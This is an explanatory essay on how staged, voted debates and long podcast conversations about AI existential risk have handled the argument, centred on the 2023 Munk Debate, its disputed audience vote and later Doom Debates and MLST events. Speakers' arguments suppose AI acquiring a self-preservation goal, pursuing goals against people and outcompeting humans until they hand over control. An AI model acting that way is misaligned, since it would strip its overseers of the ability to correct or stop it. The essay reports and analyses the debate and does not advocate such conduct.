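# Long open conversations and timed staged debates about AI existential risk: what each format brought out

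## The two formats and the debates compared

AI existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Researchers disagree about whether the risk is real, how large it is and what to do about it. Since 2023 they have argued about much of this in public, mainly in staged debates and streamed conversations. The staged debates run for about an hour and a half before an audience that votes. The streamed conversations have run for more than four hours, with no vote and few rules.

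### What the dispute is about

The case for worry starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental work. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the version held by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. They argue that AI progress has no ceiling at the human level and that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals. Those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, they say, because nobody has solved alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend), and a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. They therefore expect extinction if anyone builds one with anything like today's methods. Many people who share the worry put the odds lower. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI scientists alive, has suggested 10% within 20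 years as a figure for governments, and on another occasion put the risk above 50%.

The sceptics hold different positions. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks AI will stay below human ability for a long time. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023, thinks superintelligence is possible and that people will build it safely. Von Wendt, who calls himself heavily biased towards the other side, gives both summaries in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted at length in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), rejects the idea of intelligence as one quantity that rises from animals through people to machines. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, grants that dangerous systems are physically possible, but he thinks them less likely than the worriers do and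 fears what a ban would do.

The argument continues. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Later the same month Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, was still arguing for a distinction between AI safety and AI doom.

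### Why it moved onto stages and podcasts

The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, released a podcast debate between Mitchell and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell in February 2021. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), Russell argued that the quest for "true AI" is one of the great existential risks of the age. Mitchell opposed him, and in 2023 she opposed nearly the same proposition in a sold-out concert hall.

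ChatGPT had come out in between. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, had believed superintelligence was a long way off but changed his mind after ChatGPT and GPT-4. In the spring of 2023, more than a thousand people signed a letter calling for a moratorium on training large models. Munk Debates' *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) credits the letter to Elon Musk and Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who leads the Future of Life Institute. Yudkowsky called for a halt in *Time* and then sat for a four-hour interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. By June, eminent scientists had publicly taken opposite sides, and a large audience wanted to hear them.

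Podcasts were already suited to the debate about AI risk. By its own description, Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), which Tim Scarfe runs and Keith Duggar regularly appears on, already covered AI, cognitive science and the philosophy of mind at length. Hosts have wanted these debates ever since. When Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, challenged Pinker to one in autumn 2026, podcasters and debating societies swamped Alexander with offers before Pinker had replied.

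### Terms

In a staged debate, one side defends a fixed sentence, called the motion, and the other attacks it. The speeches are timed and given before an audience, with a moderator and usually a vote. The swing is the change in a side's share of the vote from before the debate to after it. *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (Munk Debates, 2023) reports a three-point swing against the motion in that year's Munk Debate, so the side opposing it won.

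A long exchange is a recorded or streamed conversation, often lasting hours, with no fixed motion and few or no timed turns. "Host" here means whoever runs the conversation, and "moderator" means a host whose job is to enforce rules and turns.

A crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change a person's conclusion on the main question. The term comes from workshops on reasoning. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of the workshop handbook, Sabien gives the example of someone who favours school dress codes because they believe the codes reduce distraction and soften class differences. If that person learned that dress codes do neither, they might drop the conclusion or discover another reason they hadn't stated. A double crux is a statement on which two people disagree and which could change either one's mind.

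Sabien also explains why a debate may be a poor place to look for one. People who argue to win have a reason to hide the belief their position depends on, since an opponent who found it would know what to attack. They might bury it among eleven supporting points and hope the opponent wastes time on the rest. Sabien admits that the technique rests on informal theory and has not been formally studied, so the definition is more useful here than any claim that the method works.

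Three tests separate a crux from an ordinary point of dispute:

1. A debater names it, as a belief on which the conclusion rests.
2. The opponent accepts it as a real disagreement, and doesn't simply concede it or wave it away as beside the point.
3. Changing it would change the conclusion.

The third test matters most here. George Hotz, a hacker and founder of the driver-assistance company comma.ai, told Yudkowsky that "foom", an AI's very fast rise to superintelligence through improving itself, was unlikely. Glasp's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023) summarises Yudkowsky's reply that a gradual advance could be an existential risk too. The two disagreed about speed, but Yudkowsky would still have expected disaster if he had come to share Hotz's view of it, so speed was at most a crux for Hotz.

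The second test can also mislead, because people can agree on words and mean different things by them. Sabien retells a story about CIA analysts in the 1950s who all agreed to the phrase "serious possibility" in a report, though the probabilities they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%.

### The events

Ten events matter most for comparing the formats. The speakers not yet introduced are Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture; Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who campaigned online for faster AI progress under the name Beff Jezos; Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software maker; Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group; Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the safety organisation Resolution; and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind.

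| Date | Speakers | Length | Host | Motion or question | Timed turns | Audience vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2023 | Bengio and Tegmark against LeCun and Mitchell (Munk Debate, Toronto) | 1 h 33 min | Rudyard Griffiths, moderator | Motion: "AI research and development poses an existential threat" | Openings, rebuttals, closings | Before and after |
| August 2023 | Leahy and Hotz | About 1 h 30 min | MLST | None | Opening statements only | None |
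| 15 August 2023 | Hotz and Yudkowsky | About 1 h 30 min | Patel, moderator | None | None | None |
| Early 2024 | Leahy and Verdon | About 3 h | MLST | None | None | None |
| November 2024 | Yudkowsky and Wolfram | Over 4 h 13 min | MLST | None | None | None |
| 21 November 2025 | Tegmark and Ball | 1 h 51 min | Liron Shapira (Doom Debates) | Fixed question: ban superintelligence until it has scientific consensus and public support? | Short openings and closings | None |
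| Undated | Kokotajlo and Ball (an "anti-debate") | Not given | Liv Boeree | Fixed prompt: government regulation, or the market and tech CEOs? | Set stages | None announced |
| 6 June 2026 | Shapira against a series of challengers (Berkeley) | Varied by challenger | Doom Debates | Three fixed claims | Each challenger's turn ended on a vote | On when to change challenger |
| August 2026 | Yudkowsky and Irving (ILIAD III conference) | 1 h 30 min | Speakers set the agenda | None | None | None |
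| 27 November 2026 | Kokotajlo and Erdil | Over 1 h 23 min | Patel | None | None | None |

Published lengths are inexact. The Munk event listing gives the end time as both 8:45 and 8:30, while the podcast, Munk Debates' *Be it Resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat* (2023), runs for 1 hour 33 minutes. Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025) runs for 1 hour 51 minutes, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a re-release of the same debate, runs for about two hours. The same remark in the introduction comes at 3:05 in one version of the Leahy–Verdon recording and at 8:14 in another. People usually call the Yudkowsky–Wolfram conversation four hours long, but the last chapter of Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* begins at 4:13:01. These differences are too small to move any event from one format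 to the other, but they make comparisons to the minute pointless.

### A range with two ends

The events do not divide neatly into "timed" and "unmoderated". The Munk Debate, the most tightly run event in the table, began with 24 minutes of opening statements, six for each of the four speakers, and each speaker later had a short rebuttal and a closing statement. But according to von Wendt's account, it also had about 40 minutes of open discussion in the middle, so its longest block had no speaking clock. Griffiths had also interviewed each speaker at some length beforehand, and The Hub (2023) published the interviews, so viewers could also find a long conversation with LeCun or Mitchell, though without an opponent.

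The MLST debates were looser but still had some structure. They had a host, and Leahy and Hotz gave opening statements. MLST advertised another debate, between Leahy and the IBM software engineer Grady Booch, as "moderated and structured", with 60 or 90 minutes planned and audience questions towards the end. Leahy and Verdon's three-hour debate had no motion, but the first chapter after the introduction in *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* is about whether any technology should be banned, which would have worked as a motion.

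The debate between Tegmark and Ball falls between the two formats. It had a fixed question, as in Toronto, but most of the time was loosely structured, as on MLST. According to the timestamps Shapira published in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, the opening statements took a little over five minutes and the closing section about eleven, with about 84 minutes between them. Shapira told the speakers early on that they could cross-examine each other "pretty freely".

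The later events combine parts of the two formats in other ways. Boeree began with classical debate, then had Kokotajlo and Ball steelman each other (state the opponent's view in its strongest form), attack their own arguments and look for a synthesis. Shapira (2026) defended three fixed claims in Berkeley while the audience voted on when the next challenger came up, so the vote served as a kind of time limit. Yudkowsky and Irving had no motion. *Transcript*, edited by gustaf (2026), records that they opened by taking turns to state beliefs and raising or lowering a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Introducing Kokotajlo and Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) said he wouldn't call their conversation exactly a debate.

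### Why no pair of events isolates one cause

Nobody has run an experiment that varied only the length while keeping the same speakers and the same question. The long conversations and staged debates that took place differed in almost every respect, not only length.

The Munk Debate and the conversation between Yudkowsky and Wolfram are the two extremes. The debate had four speakers, a moderator, a ticketed hall and a vote, and ran 93 minutes. The conversation ran more than 253 minutes with no vote, and its online audience had chosen a specialist podcast. The gap is wider per speaker, since an equal split gives each Munk debater at most 23 minutes and Yudkowsky and Wolfram more than two hours each. If the conversation went deeper, the extra time per speaker could explain it, but so could the lack of a vote to win or the two men themselves. New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine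 Learning Street Talk]* (2024), a listener's review, says the pair had connected by the fourth hour, which sounds like an effect of length. It also says they "worked hard at understanding" whenever they began to talk past each other, and two stubborn people could have talked for four hours without doing that.

Some speakers appear more than once, which makes comparison a little easier. Hotz debated Leahy and then Yudkowsky in the same month, for about 90 minutes each time, so differences between those two debates could come from the host or the opponent but not from length. Mitchell faced nearly the same motion in 2021 and 2023, but against different people and with ChatGPT released in between. Tegmark argued on stage in Toronto and later on Shapira's podcast, but the question changed from whether AI poses an existential threat to whether governments should ban superintelligence.

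The date also matters. In June 2023 the four Munk debaters could argue about whether superhuman AI was coming in the foreseeable future. By November 2026 Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research during 2027, and Erdil, the sceptic of the pair, put the chance of a software-driven explosion in AI ability within three years at 10–20%. Two people who start from those views have less to settle before they reach a crux, whatever the format.

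The format also affects who takes part. Pinker declined Alexander's challenge to an in-person debate, saying such debates are confrontational and poor at finding truth, and the two argued by open letter instead. Alexander agreed with him about debates. Some of the most careful sceptics and worriers may therefore be missing from the table, and staged debates probably deter more of them than long podcasts do.

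## How the Munk Debate's motion and clock divided the argument

The four debaters in Toronto in June 2023 formed two teams but held at least three positions. The motion allowed this, and the timetable gave them little chance to clarify the differences.

### Stage by stage

Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, gives the fullest account of who argued what and when. It often leaves the speaker unnamed and writes "Yann" as "John", so it is a fair guide to the order of topics but a poor record of anyone's exact words.

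The sides alternated in their opening statements. Tegmark went first and argued that the "blast radius" of technology has grown as people moved from rocks to nuclear and biological weapons, and that superhuman AI would extend it further. He gave three routes to disaster: an AI whose goals clash with ours, a person who tells an obedient AI to kill, and a world in which AI outcompetes people at work, in war and in government until they have handed over control. LeCun granted that current systems may not be controllable. He proposed replacing them with "objective-driven AI", in which engineers build in the objectives and safety constraints that govern the system's behavior. He expected this to take hard engineering, as making turbojets safe did, and he wanted the systems to be open source.

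Bengio argued that the brain is a machine, so there is no scientific reason why people couldn't build one as smart, perhaps within a few years or a few decades. He said that once the method was available, somebody might use it to do harm, or a machine might acquire the goal of preserving itself. Mitchell spoke last and went through the scenarios one at a time. She said that neither a malevolent superintelligence nor a well-meaning one that misreads its instructions was realistic for the foreseeable future. On terrorists using AI, she said that they could already find instructions for weapons online and that society's complexity gets in their way.

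Each speaker then had three minutes to rebut twelve minutes of opposing argument, so they had to choose what to answer. The time marks in the summary suggest that they kept to the limit, since LeCun's and Bengio's rebuttals each ran a little under three minutes. Tegmark asked his opponents for a probability and a plan, and asked LeCun how he would stop someone from giving a submissive AI the goal of world domination. LeCun again compared AI safety to turbojets, and described starting with a system as smart as a mouse and checking its behaviour at each step up. Bengio replied that proposing a solution implies there is a problem. Mitchell said that researchers in the 1950s and 60s had also wrongly predicted superintelligent machines.

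The open discussion began with Griffiths reading out the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk. It then covered misinformation, the Manhattan Project, drug regulation, whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate, whether ChatGPT can deceive, and whether people lose skills when they adopt new tools. Video Highlight divides the discussion into more than twenty sections with headings.

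The closing statements seem to have run in the reverse order of the openings. Mitchell warned that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms already happening. Bengio asked for preparation, and LeCun said that countermeasures had always turned up before. Tegmark spent part of his closing on the meaning of the motion, telling the audience that a chance above zero was enough to vote yes.

### One "no" for two different reasons

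Griffiths's interviews in The Hub with the speakers and von Wendt's table of positions in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* together show fairly precisely what each speaker believed.

| Speaker | Side | Is superhuman AI near? | If it came, would it endanger humanity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | For | Perhaps very near; he cited people who expected it within two years | Yes, by any of three routes, unless regulation caught up |
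| Bengio | For | A few years or a few decades away | Quite possibly, through misuse or loss of control |
| LeCun | Against | Foreseeable, though important parts were missing | No, because people would make it safe or decline to build it |
| Mitchell | Against | Not in the foreseeable future | No, because a machine that smart would understand what people want |

LeCun agrees with his opponents in the third column. Bengio told Griffiths that LeCun was among the experts who thought AI smarter than people could come in just a few years. A motion such as "superhuman AI is possible in the foreseeable future" would have put LeCun on the same side as Bengio and Tegmark, with only Mitchell opposed.

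The case for the motion is that superhuman AI will arrive and that people may fail to keep it from doing terminal harm. Refuting either claim defeats the case, so LeCun and Mitchell could both vote no in good conscience without sharing a view. Their views conflicted, because LeCun's safety engineering could wait if Mitchell was right, and her main argument was wrong if LeCun was right. Neither had any reason to say so during the debate, and their opponents had to answer both. Evidence of rapid progress was a reply to Mitchell but not to LeCun, who already expected progress. Their opponents could answer LeCun by raising doubts about control, but Mitchell could dismiss those doubts as premature.

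The economist Joshua Gans opposed the motion both before and after the debate, for a third set of reasons that nobody on stage had offered. In *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all* (2023), written the next morning, he assumed that superintelligence would arrive but doubted that it would bother to fight people for the Earth's small share of the universe's resources. He also thought that it would hesitate to improve itself, since an improved version might escape its control just as it had escaped ours. Finally, he argued that if superintelligences usually brought civilisations to an end, alien ones ought to have reached us by now. Gans thought that Bengio and Mitchell agreed more than they realised, and the interviews partly support this. Asked for the one thing to take away, Bengio began with people who misuse powerful AI, on purpose or by mistake, and Mitchell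 told Griffiths that the bad actor was the only plausible scenario on the other side. They disagreed about whether society's layers of protection would hold, which is a narrower question than the motion.

The wording of the motion made this harder to see. "AI research and development poses an existential threat" gives no date, probability or type of AI. Griffiths told Mitchell beforehand that the organisers had chosen "existential" on purpose, as a high bar, and he read out a definition of the word on stage, but "poses" stayed undefined. *Munk Debate on AI*, a blog post from October 2025, quotes Tegmark as saying, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", and LeCun as calling the risk negligible. LeCun compared the danger to that of an asteroid, which Tegmark put at one in a hundred million, according to von Wendt. Even a risk that small would make the motion true as Tegmark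 read it, so the two statements are compatible.

The same post proposes a different motion, that we should slow down AI capabilities research for the sake of humanity. The teams would probably have stayed the same, since Mitchell warned in her opening against halting research and LeCun thought too much caution would stifle it. But Mitchell and LeCun would have had a common claim to defend.

### Sixty-seven seconds

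Each speaker had nine minutes in total for an opening and a rebuttal. The 40 minutes of open discussion added ten more each, if the four shared the time equally and Griffiths used none.

Von Wendt's table lists nine questions, from the probability of disaster to whether a superintelligence would seek power. A speaker with ten minutes to cover them all would have 67 seconds for each, or about 170 words at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute.

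A disagreement also needs two people, and the two speakers on each side made four opposing pairs. Four pairs and nine questions make 36 possible exchanges, so forty minutes again allows 67 seconds for each, now shared by two people. In practice the speakers didn't divide the time evenly, some pairs never debated some questions, and the openings had already covered some of the material. As a rough guide, though, a minute is enough for a claim and an objection, but usually not for an answer to the objection.

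At that pace, listeners could miss what a number referred to. Von Wendt, who could rewind the video, recorded a figure from Bengio as a 10–50% probability of existential risk. Bengio corrected this in the comments under the post. The range was for the arrival of superhuman AI, and it came from a show of hands among reinforcement-learning researchers at a workshop, most of whom had little or no exposure to AI safety. Some people in the hall, who did not have his correction, presumably made the same mistake.

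LeCun's design fared no better. He told Griffiths that he had a potential solution to the safety problem, that nobody had built it yet, and that "we don't know if it works". A moment later he said that he had a solution and so wasn't worried. He also said that today's language models would be intrinsically unsafe if they scaled up to human-level intelligence, though he didn't believe they would get there and expected people to abandon them. His belief in the design might well have been a crux, because if it wouldn't work, he would lose much of his optimism and be left with his trust that people would stop. Tegmark asked several times what the plan was, but in Video Highlight's summary of the discussion nobody examines the design. The nearest anyone comes is comparing the choice of a machine's goals to writing laws.

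### Misreading our goals, or not caring about them

One exchange can be followed nearly from start to finish. In her opening, Mitchell attacked what she called the fallacy of dumb superintelligence, the idea that a machine could be smarter than us in every respect and still misunderstand a request. She argued that understanding requests is part of being smart, so a machine able to fix climate change would also grasp why people wanted it fixed and know that they didn't want to go extinct in the process. She added that it would make no sense to give unchecked power to a machine without that much common sense.

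The standard reply is that the machine would understand us and not care, because more intelligence would improve its knowledge of what we want without giving it any reason to act on that knowledge. A commenter under von Wendt's post pointed out that Mitchell's remark gave her opponents the ideal opening for this reply and that they missed it. In the summary, none of the rebuttals includes it.

A speaker for the motion later argued that intelligence is a tool that can serve good or bad ends, that a smarter Hitler would have been worse, and that it is naive to expect a smarter AI to care about people. An analogy with the extinct mammoths made the same point. This addressed whether a clever machine would be kind, whereas Mitchell had asked whether a clever machine could misunderstand. Nobody told the audience that the argument also answered Mitchell, because a machine that doesn't care about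 people could be dangerous without misunderstanding them. The discussion moved on to drug regulation. When the speakers later returned to superintelligent machines that misinterpret our goals, they didn't take this argument into account.

Bengio and Tegmark were partly responsible for this. In his interview Tegmark gave an example that involves no misunderstanding: people cut down the rainforest for money, and species that lived there died out as a by-product. Bengio said that a mismatch between what we intend and what we write down could lead to "actions that maybe the AI doesn't realize is really bad for us". Mitchell's objection works well against Bengio's version but doesn't apply to Tegmark's. A listener who heard both would have needed help to see the difference.

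If one of them had made the reply clearly, Mitchell could still have answered it. She had said in her opening that intelligence includes insight into one's own goals, so she could have asked why a machine with that insight would keep pursuing goals it could see were disastrous. She had also told Griffiths that current systems have no desires. Bengio would then have had to explain where the goals come from, and he had an answer ready. He could have said that almost any goal makes it useful to survive, and survival makes it useful to control one's surroundings. Whether future systems will have goals of the kind this argument needs is an open question, and the two sides disagreed about it. Reaching it would have taken about five turns on one subject, which at 67 seconds a turn is more than five of the forty minutes.

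The discussion had no speaking clock, and either Tegmark or Bengio could have dropped another subject to stay on this one. They may have judged, perhaps correctly, that the audience would rather hear about Hitler and mammoths.

### Russell and Mitchell, with one pair and 48 minutes

Mitchell had made the same argument to Stuart Russell two years earlier, and Russell did reply to it. Munk Debates' *Be it resolved* (2021) lists their podcast debate as 48 minutes long. An equal split would give each speaker 24 minutes, about the same as in Toronto, but Russell and Mitchell each had only one opponent to answer.

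The motion called the quest for "true AI" one of the great existential risks of our time. Munk Debates' *The Rise of Thinking Machines Debate*, the organisers' page for the episode, presents the dispute mainly as one about how close superintelligent machines are, with some scientists saying they are not far off and critics saying that AI is nowhere close to human understanding. Mitchell made the critics' argument. According to the Computing Community Consortium, on whose council she sat, she said that seven decades of research had shown AI to be much harder than anyone thought. She wanted people to worry instead about surveillance, biased systems and the use of untrustworthy systems. Russell compared today's AI to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. A system that pursues one fixed objective, such as clicks on a web page, ignores everything left out of that objective.

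Much of the time, however, went to arguing about the word "intelligence". *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a post by an independent researcher later that year, describes how this happened. Mitchell argued that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out some simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be wrong to call its intelligence superhuman. Russell gave a reply that Mitchell's opponents in Toronto never quite made. He said that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as easily as good ones (the orthogonality thesis), and that nobody knows how to write down everything we value as a single objective.

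Russell and Mitchell's exchange about intelligence settled nothing, and the post suggests that they were using the word in different senses. For Russell, an intelligent system was one that could steer the future flexibly towards many different goals. For Mitchell, it was something nearer to a system that is helpful and friendly. Both uses are reasonable, and the post grants that hers may be closer to ordinary English, since few people would call a corporation intelligent just because it pursues one rigid goal effectively. They never got to the more useful question of whether systems with Russell's kind of intelligence but without Mitchell's could be an existential risk.

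The wording of the motion probably pushed them that way. Because it said "true AI", Mitchell could win by definition, arguing that a machine that destroys the world isn't truly intelligent and so isn't true AI. Russell had to dispute that definition or lose the argument. The 2023 motion improved on this by dropping the phrase, but Mitchell made her argument again, this time as the "fallacy of dumb superintelligence".

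With more time for each disagreement, the speakers got only one turn further. Asking what each of them meant by "intelligence" might have taken Russell or Griffiths two minutes.

### What the clock was good for

Gans complained that nobody in Toronto had convinced him in either direction, because they were all "too superficial". In MLST's commentary on the debate, Scarfe and his guest David Foster similarly complained that Tegmark had given no credible mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. That is a little harsh, since he did describe a mechanism of sorts, in which competition leads companies, then armies and governments, to hand control to machines. But he had six minutes for his whole case, and he gave malicious use and misaligned goals no more than a sketch.

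Those six minutes were still enough for each speaker to set out a case that a newcomer could follow from beginning to end. At 150 words a minute, they come to about 900 words, the length of a newspaper opinion piece. The next day, Gans summarised each of the four speakers in a sentence or so and thought his summaries were pretty fair. He isn't a pure layman, since he published on superintelligence in 2018, but few people could do the same after a conversation of several hours. Von Wendt, who strongly favoured the motion and was unhappy with the result, still called the structure good and the debate fair.

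Equal turns also protect people who have less stamina or a less popular view. Nobody could win in Toronto by talking longest, or by making claims until the other side was too tired to answer them. The protection was weaker in the open discussion, where only Griffiths kept speakers from taking more than their share of the time.

Mitchell had the most to gain from the clock. She was the only one of the four who thought superhuman AI was too remote to worry about, and her partner disagreed with her on that as much as her opponents did. She still got the same six minutes as the others, and no one was allowed to interrupt her. In an untimed conversation with three people who all expected superhuman AI, she might have spent most of the evening discussing when it might arrive and never reached her other arguments.

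## What the audience vote measured

LeCun and Mitchell won the Munk Debate, although nearly two-thirds of the audience still sided with Bengio and Tegmark at the end. The Munk series uses Oxford-style voting, in which the audience votes before and after the debate and the side that gains share wins. If the audience voted only at the end, the result would mostly reflect which side they had favoured beforehand.

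In Toronto, 67% of the audience voted for the motion at the start and 33% against. The final count was 64 to 36, and Munk Debates lists the result as a three-point swing to the con team. The organisers had also asked before the debate whether people were open to changing their minds, and 92% said yes, which Griffiths called extraordinary and possibly a record for the series. Three points is a small swing for such an open-minded audience, and for the series, whose 33 scored debates up to November 2026 have a median swing of six points. The audience may not have moved even that far, because the second vote went wrong.

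### The second vote

The voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so Griffiths asked for a show of hands. A viewer who later counted the hands visible behind the stage in the recording got almost a tie. A result of 61 to 39 also appears in the recording, without explanation. The organisers then asked the audience to vote by email and eventually published a result of 64 to 36. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, put the con side's gain at four points rather than the official three, which may be due to rounding. The gap between 61 and 64 is harder to explain by rounding, and it is as large as the official swing.

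The series had announced a wrong result before. In November 2018 Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, debated the writer David Frum about populism, and the organisers told the audience that Bannon had won many of them over. Griffiths told HuffPost Canada (2018) that they had used real-time electronic voting for the first time, after years of paper ballots. According to the correction on Munk Debates' *The Rise of Populism Debate*, someone had displayed the answers to a different question, which asked whether people were open to changing their minds. The real result was no change. Now Toronto reported that 28% of the roughly 3,000 people there backed Bannon's side, the same share as at the start.

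### Three points and an unknown number of emails

The number of people who answered the 2023 email isn't public, so any estimate of the error has to use assumed counts. About 3,000 votes before the debate is a reasonable guess, since the Bannon and Frum debate drew about 3,000 people to the same hall and Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* describes the AI debate as sold out. Suppose 500 people then voted by email.

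The standard error of the difference is roughly how far apart two samples of these sizes would typically fall by luck, if opinion hadn't changed:

√(0.67 × 0.33 / 3,000 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 500) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 points.

The swing is 1.3 times its standard error. Luck alone would produce a swing of three points or more, in either direction, about one time in five. The 95% interval runs from a loss of about 7.5 points for the motion to a gain of about 1.5. Nearly all the uncertainty arises because only 500 people replied by email. With 1,500 replies, the standard error would be about 1.5 points and the swing would start to look like more than chance.

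This calculation makes the vote look more reliable than it was, because it treats the people who replied as a random sample of the audience. They chose whether to reply, and a small difference in reply rates between the two sides would be enough to produce the whole result. Suppose nobody changed their mind, and 16% of the yes voters answered the email but 18% of the no voters did. The organisers would then have received 322 yes votes and 178 no votes, or 64% to 36%. People who thought their side had lost ground might well have been more likely to reply.

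The emails also arrived after people had left the hall, so they could have talked the debate over or read about it before voting. The delay may even have improved the vote. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias, the blog of the economist Robin Hanson, argued that people asked straight after a debate are mostly confused and name the side whose arguments they remember best. The reader suggested asking again a week or a month later.

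### What a net swing hides

The vote showed a net swing of three points, which means that three more people in every hundred left the yes side than joined it. The number who changed sides could be far higher, so the vote doesn't support the claim in Munk Debates (2023), a notice the organisers published a few days after the debate, that only 3% of the audience "changed their opinions".

In a hypothetical hall of 3,000 people who all vote both times, yes votes fall from 2,010 to 1,920 and no votes rise from 990 to 1,080. Each row of this table would produce that result.

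| Yes to no | No to yes | Changed sides | Share of the other camp won over by the con team | Share of the other camp won over by the pro team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 3% | 4% | 0% |
| 180 | 90 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 390 | 300 | 23% | 19% | 30% |

In the middle row, the two teams are equally persuasive, each winning over 9% of the people who came in disagreeing with it. The motion still loses three points because the yes side started with about twice as many people. So the official result is what one would expect from a draw. In the bottom row, Bengio and Tegmark are clearly the more persuasive pair but still lose. At most, 69% of the hall could have changed sides.

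Real votes sometimes behave like the bottom row. Intelligence Squared, an American series that uses the same rule, has published how individual voters switched since 2012. *Winning a Debate*, an analysis of 88 of its debates, compares the official winner with the side that converted the larger proportion both of its opponents and of the undecided. In six debates these were different sides, and in all six the official loser had started ahead. One was a 2018 debate on whether trigger warnings and safe spaces are dangerous. The yes side began with 57% and ended a point lower, while the no side gained ten points. But the yes side had won over 44% of its opponents and lost only 26% of its own supporters to them. In total, about a quarter of the audience had switched sides.

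The rule favours the side that starts out unpopular. After winning a debate on immigration, the economist Bryan Caplan pointed out in Econlib (2020) that someone defending a view nobody holds at the start cannot lose. In the Intelligence Squared data, the yes side started with at least 60% in seven debates and lost six of them. Seven debates is a tiny sample, and the analysis found no obvious bias in the more usual range of 20% to 50%. But the Munk motion started at 67%, well above that range.

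Caplan also thought the arguments that gain the most votes are ones the audience hasn't already taken into account, can easily understand and finds appealing right away. Mitchell's "fallacy of dumb superintelligence" fits that description fairly well, and the standard reply to it takes longer to explain.

People can also game the vote by pretending at the start to hold the opposite view. *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*, by the director of the Soho Forum, a New York debating series, describes a newsletter from one debater's side that proposed this. Epstein doubts that it made a difference, but he treats any margin under five points as a dead heat, which covers 14 of the forum's first 60 debates. The Munk result would narrowly miss counting as a dead heat if the margin means the gap between the two sides' changes, which was six points because one side gained three and the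 other lost three. The Soho Forum, however, counts only people who vote both times. Epstein sees the vote mainly as a way to add drama.

### Jane Street, 2011

Audiences had voted on AI risk before. In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky argued for the motion that whoever led an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the pioneers of farming and industry had, and Hanson argued against it.

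The transcript in *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011* ends with the moderator reading out what he called a "highly unscientific tally with a number of problems". The vote had gone from 45 for and 40 against to 32 for and 33 against. Both sides lost votes, but Hanson won because he lost seven and Yudkowsky lost thirteen. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson put the word "won" in quotation marks and said the result probably reflected little about him because contrarians usually win such votes. He had won an earlier vote against Caplan by narrowing a 42–10 deficit to 25–20.

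The Jane Street audience cast twenty fewer votes after the debate than before it, which was arguably the most informative result. The moderator said that many more people were undecided than before, and Hanson replied, "Good. You should be undecided." Commenters on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011) disagreed about what this meant. One noted that the drop was larger than the six-vote change in the margin, and doubted that anyone could name a winner. Another thought the rise in undecided voters was the main result, because many people in the room had probably heard the other side's arguments for the first time and realized they were less sure than they had thought.

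The two shares in the Munk vote add up to 100%, so the results showed no undecided voters. Someone who went from certain to torn but still leaned yes counted as unmoved, so the vote couldn't have measured that kind of change.

A motion's wording can also affect the vote. In 2016 Intelligence Squared debated "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence", a motion about AI in general and hardly about extinction. VICE's *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence* gives the opening vote as 30% for, 41% against and 29% undecided. An audience member writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) found the final swing unusually large. The writer remembered people struggling with the double negative and suspected that some had first voted against the motion because they thought that meant voting against AI.

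### A matched survey at Harvard

The best before-and-after figures on audience views of AI risk come from a book talk rather than a debate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at the talk, held at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered beforehand. One was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and so may understand human values better. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

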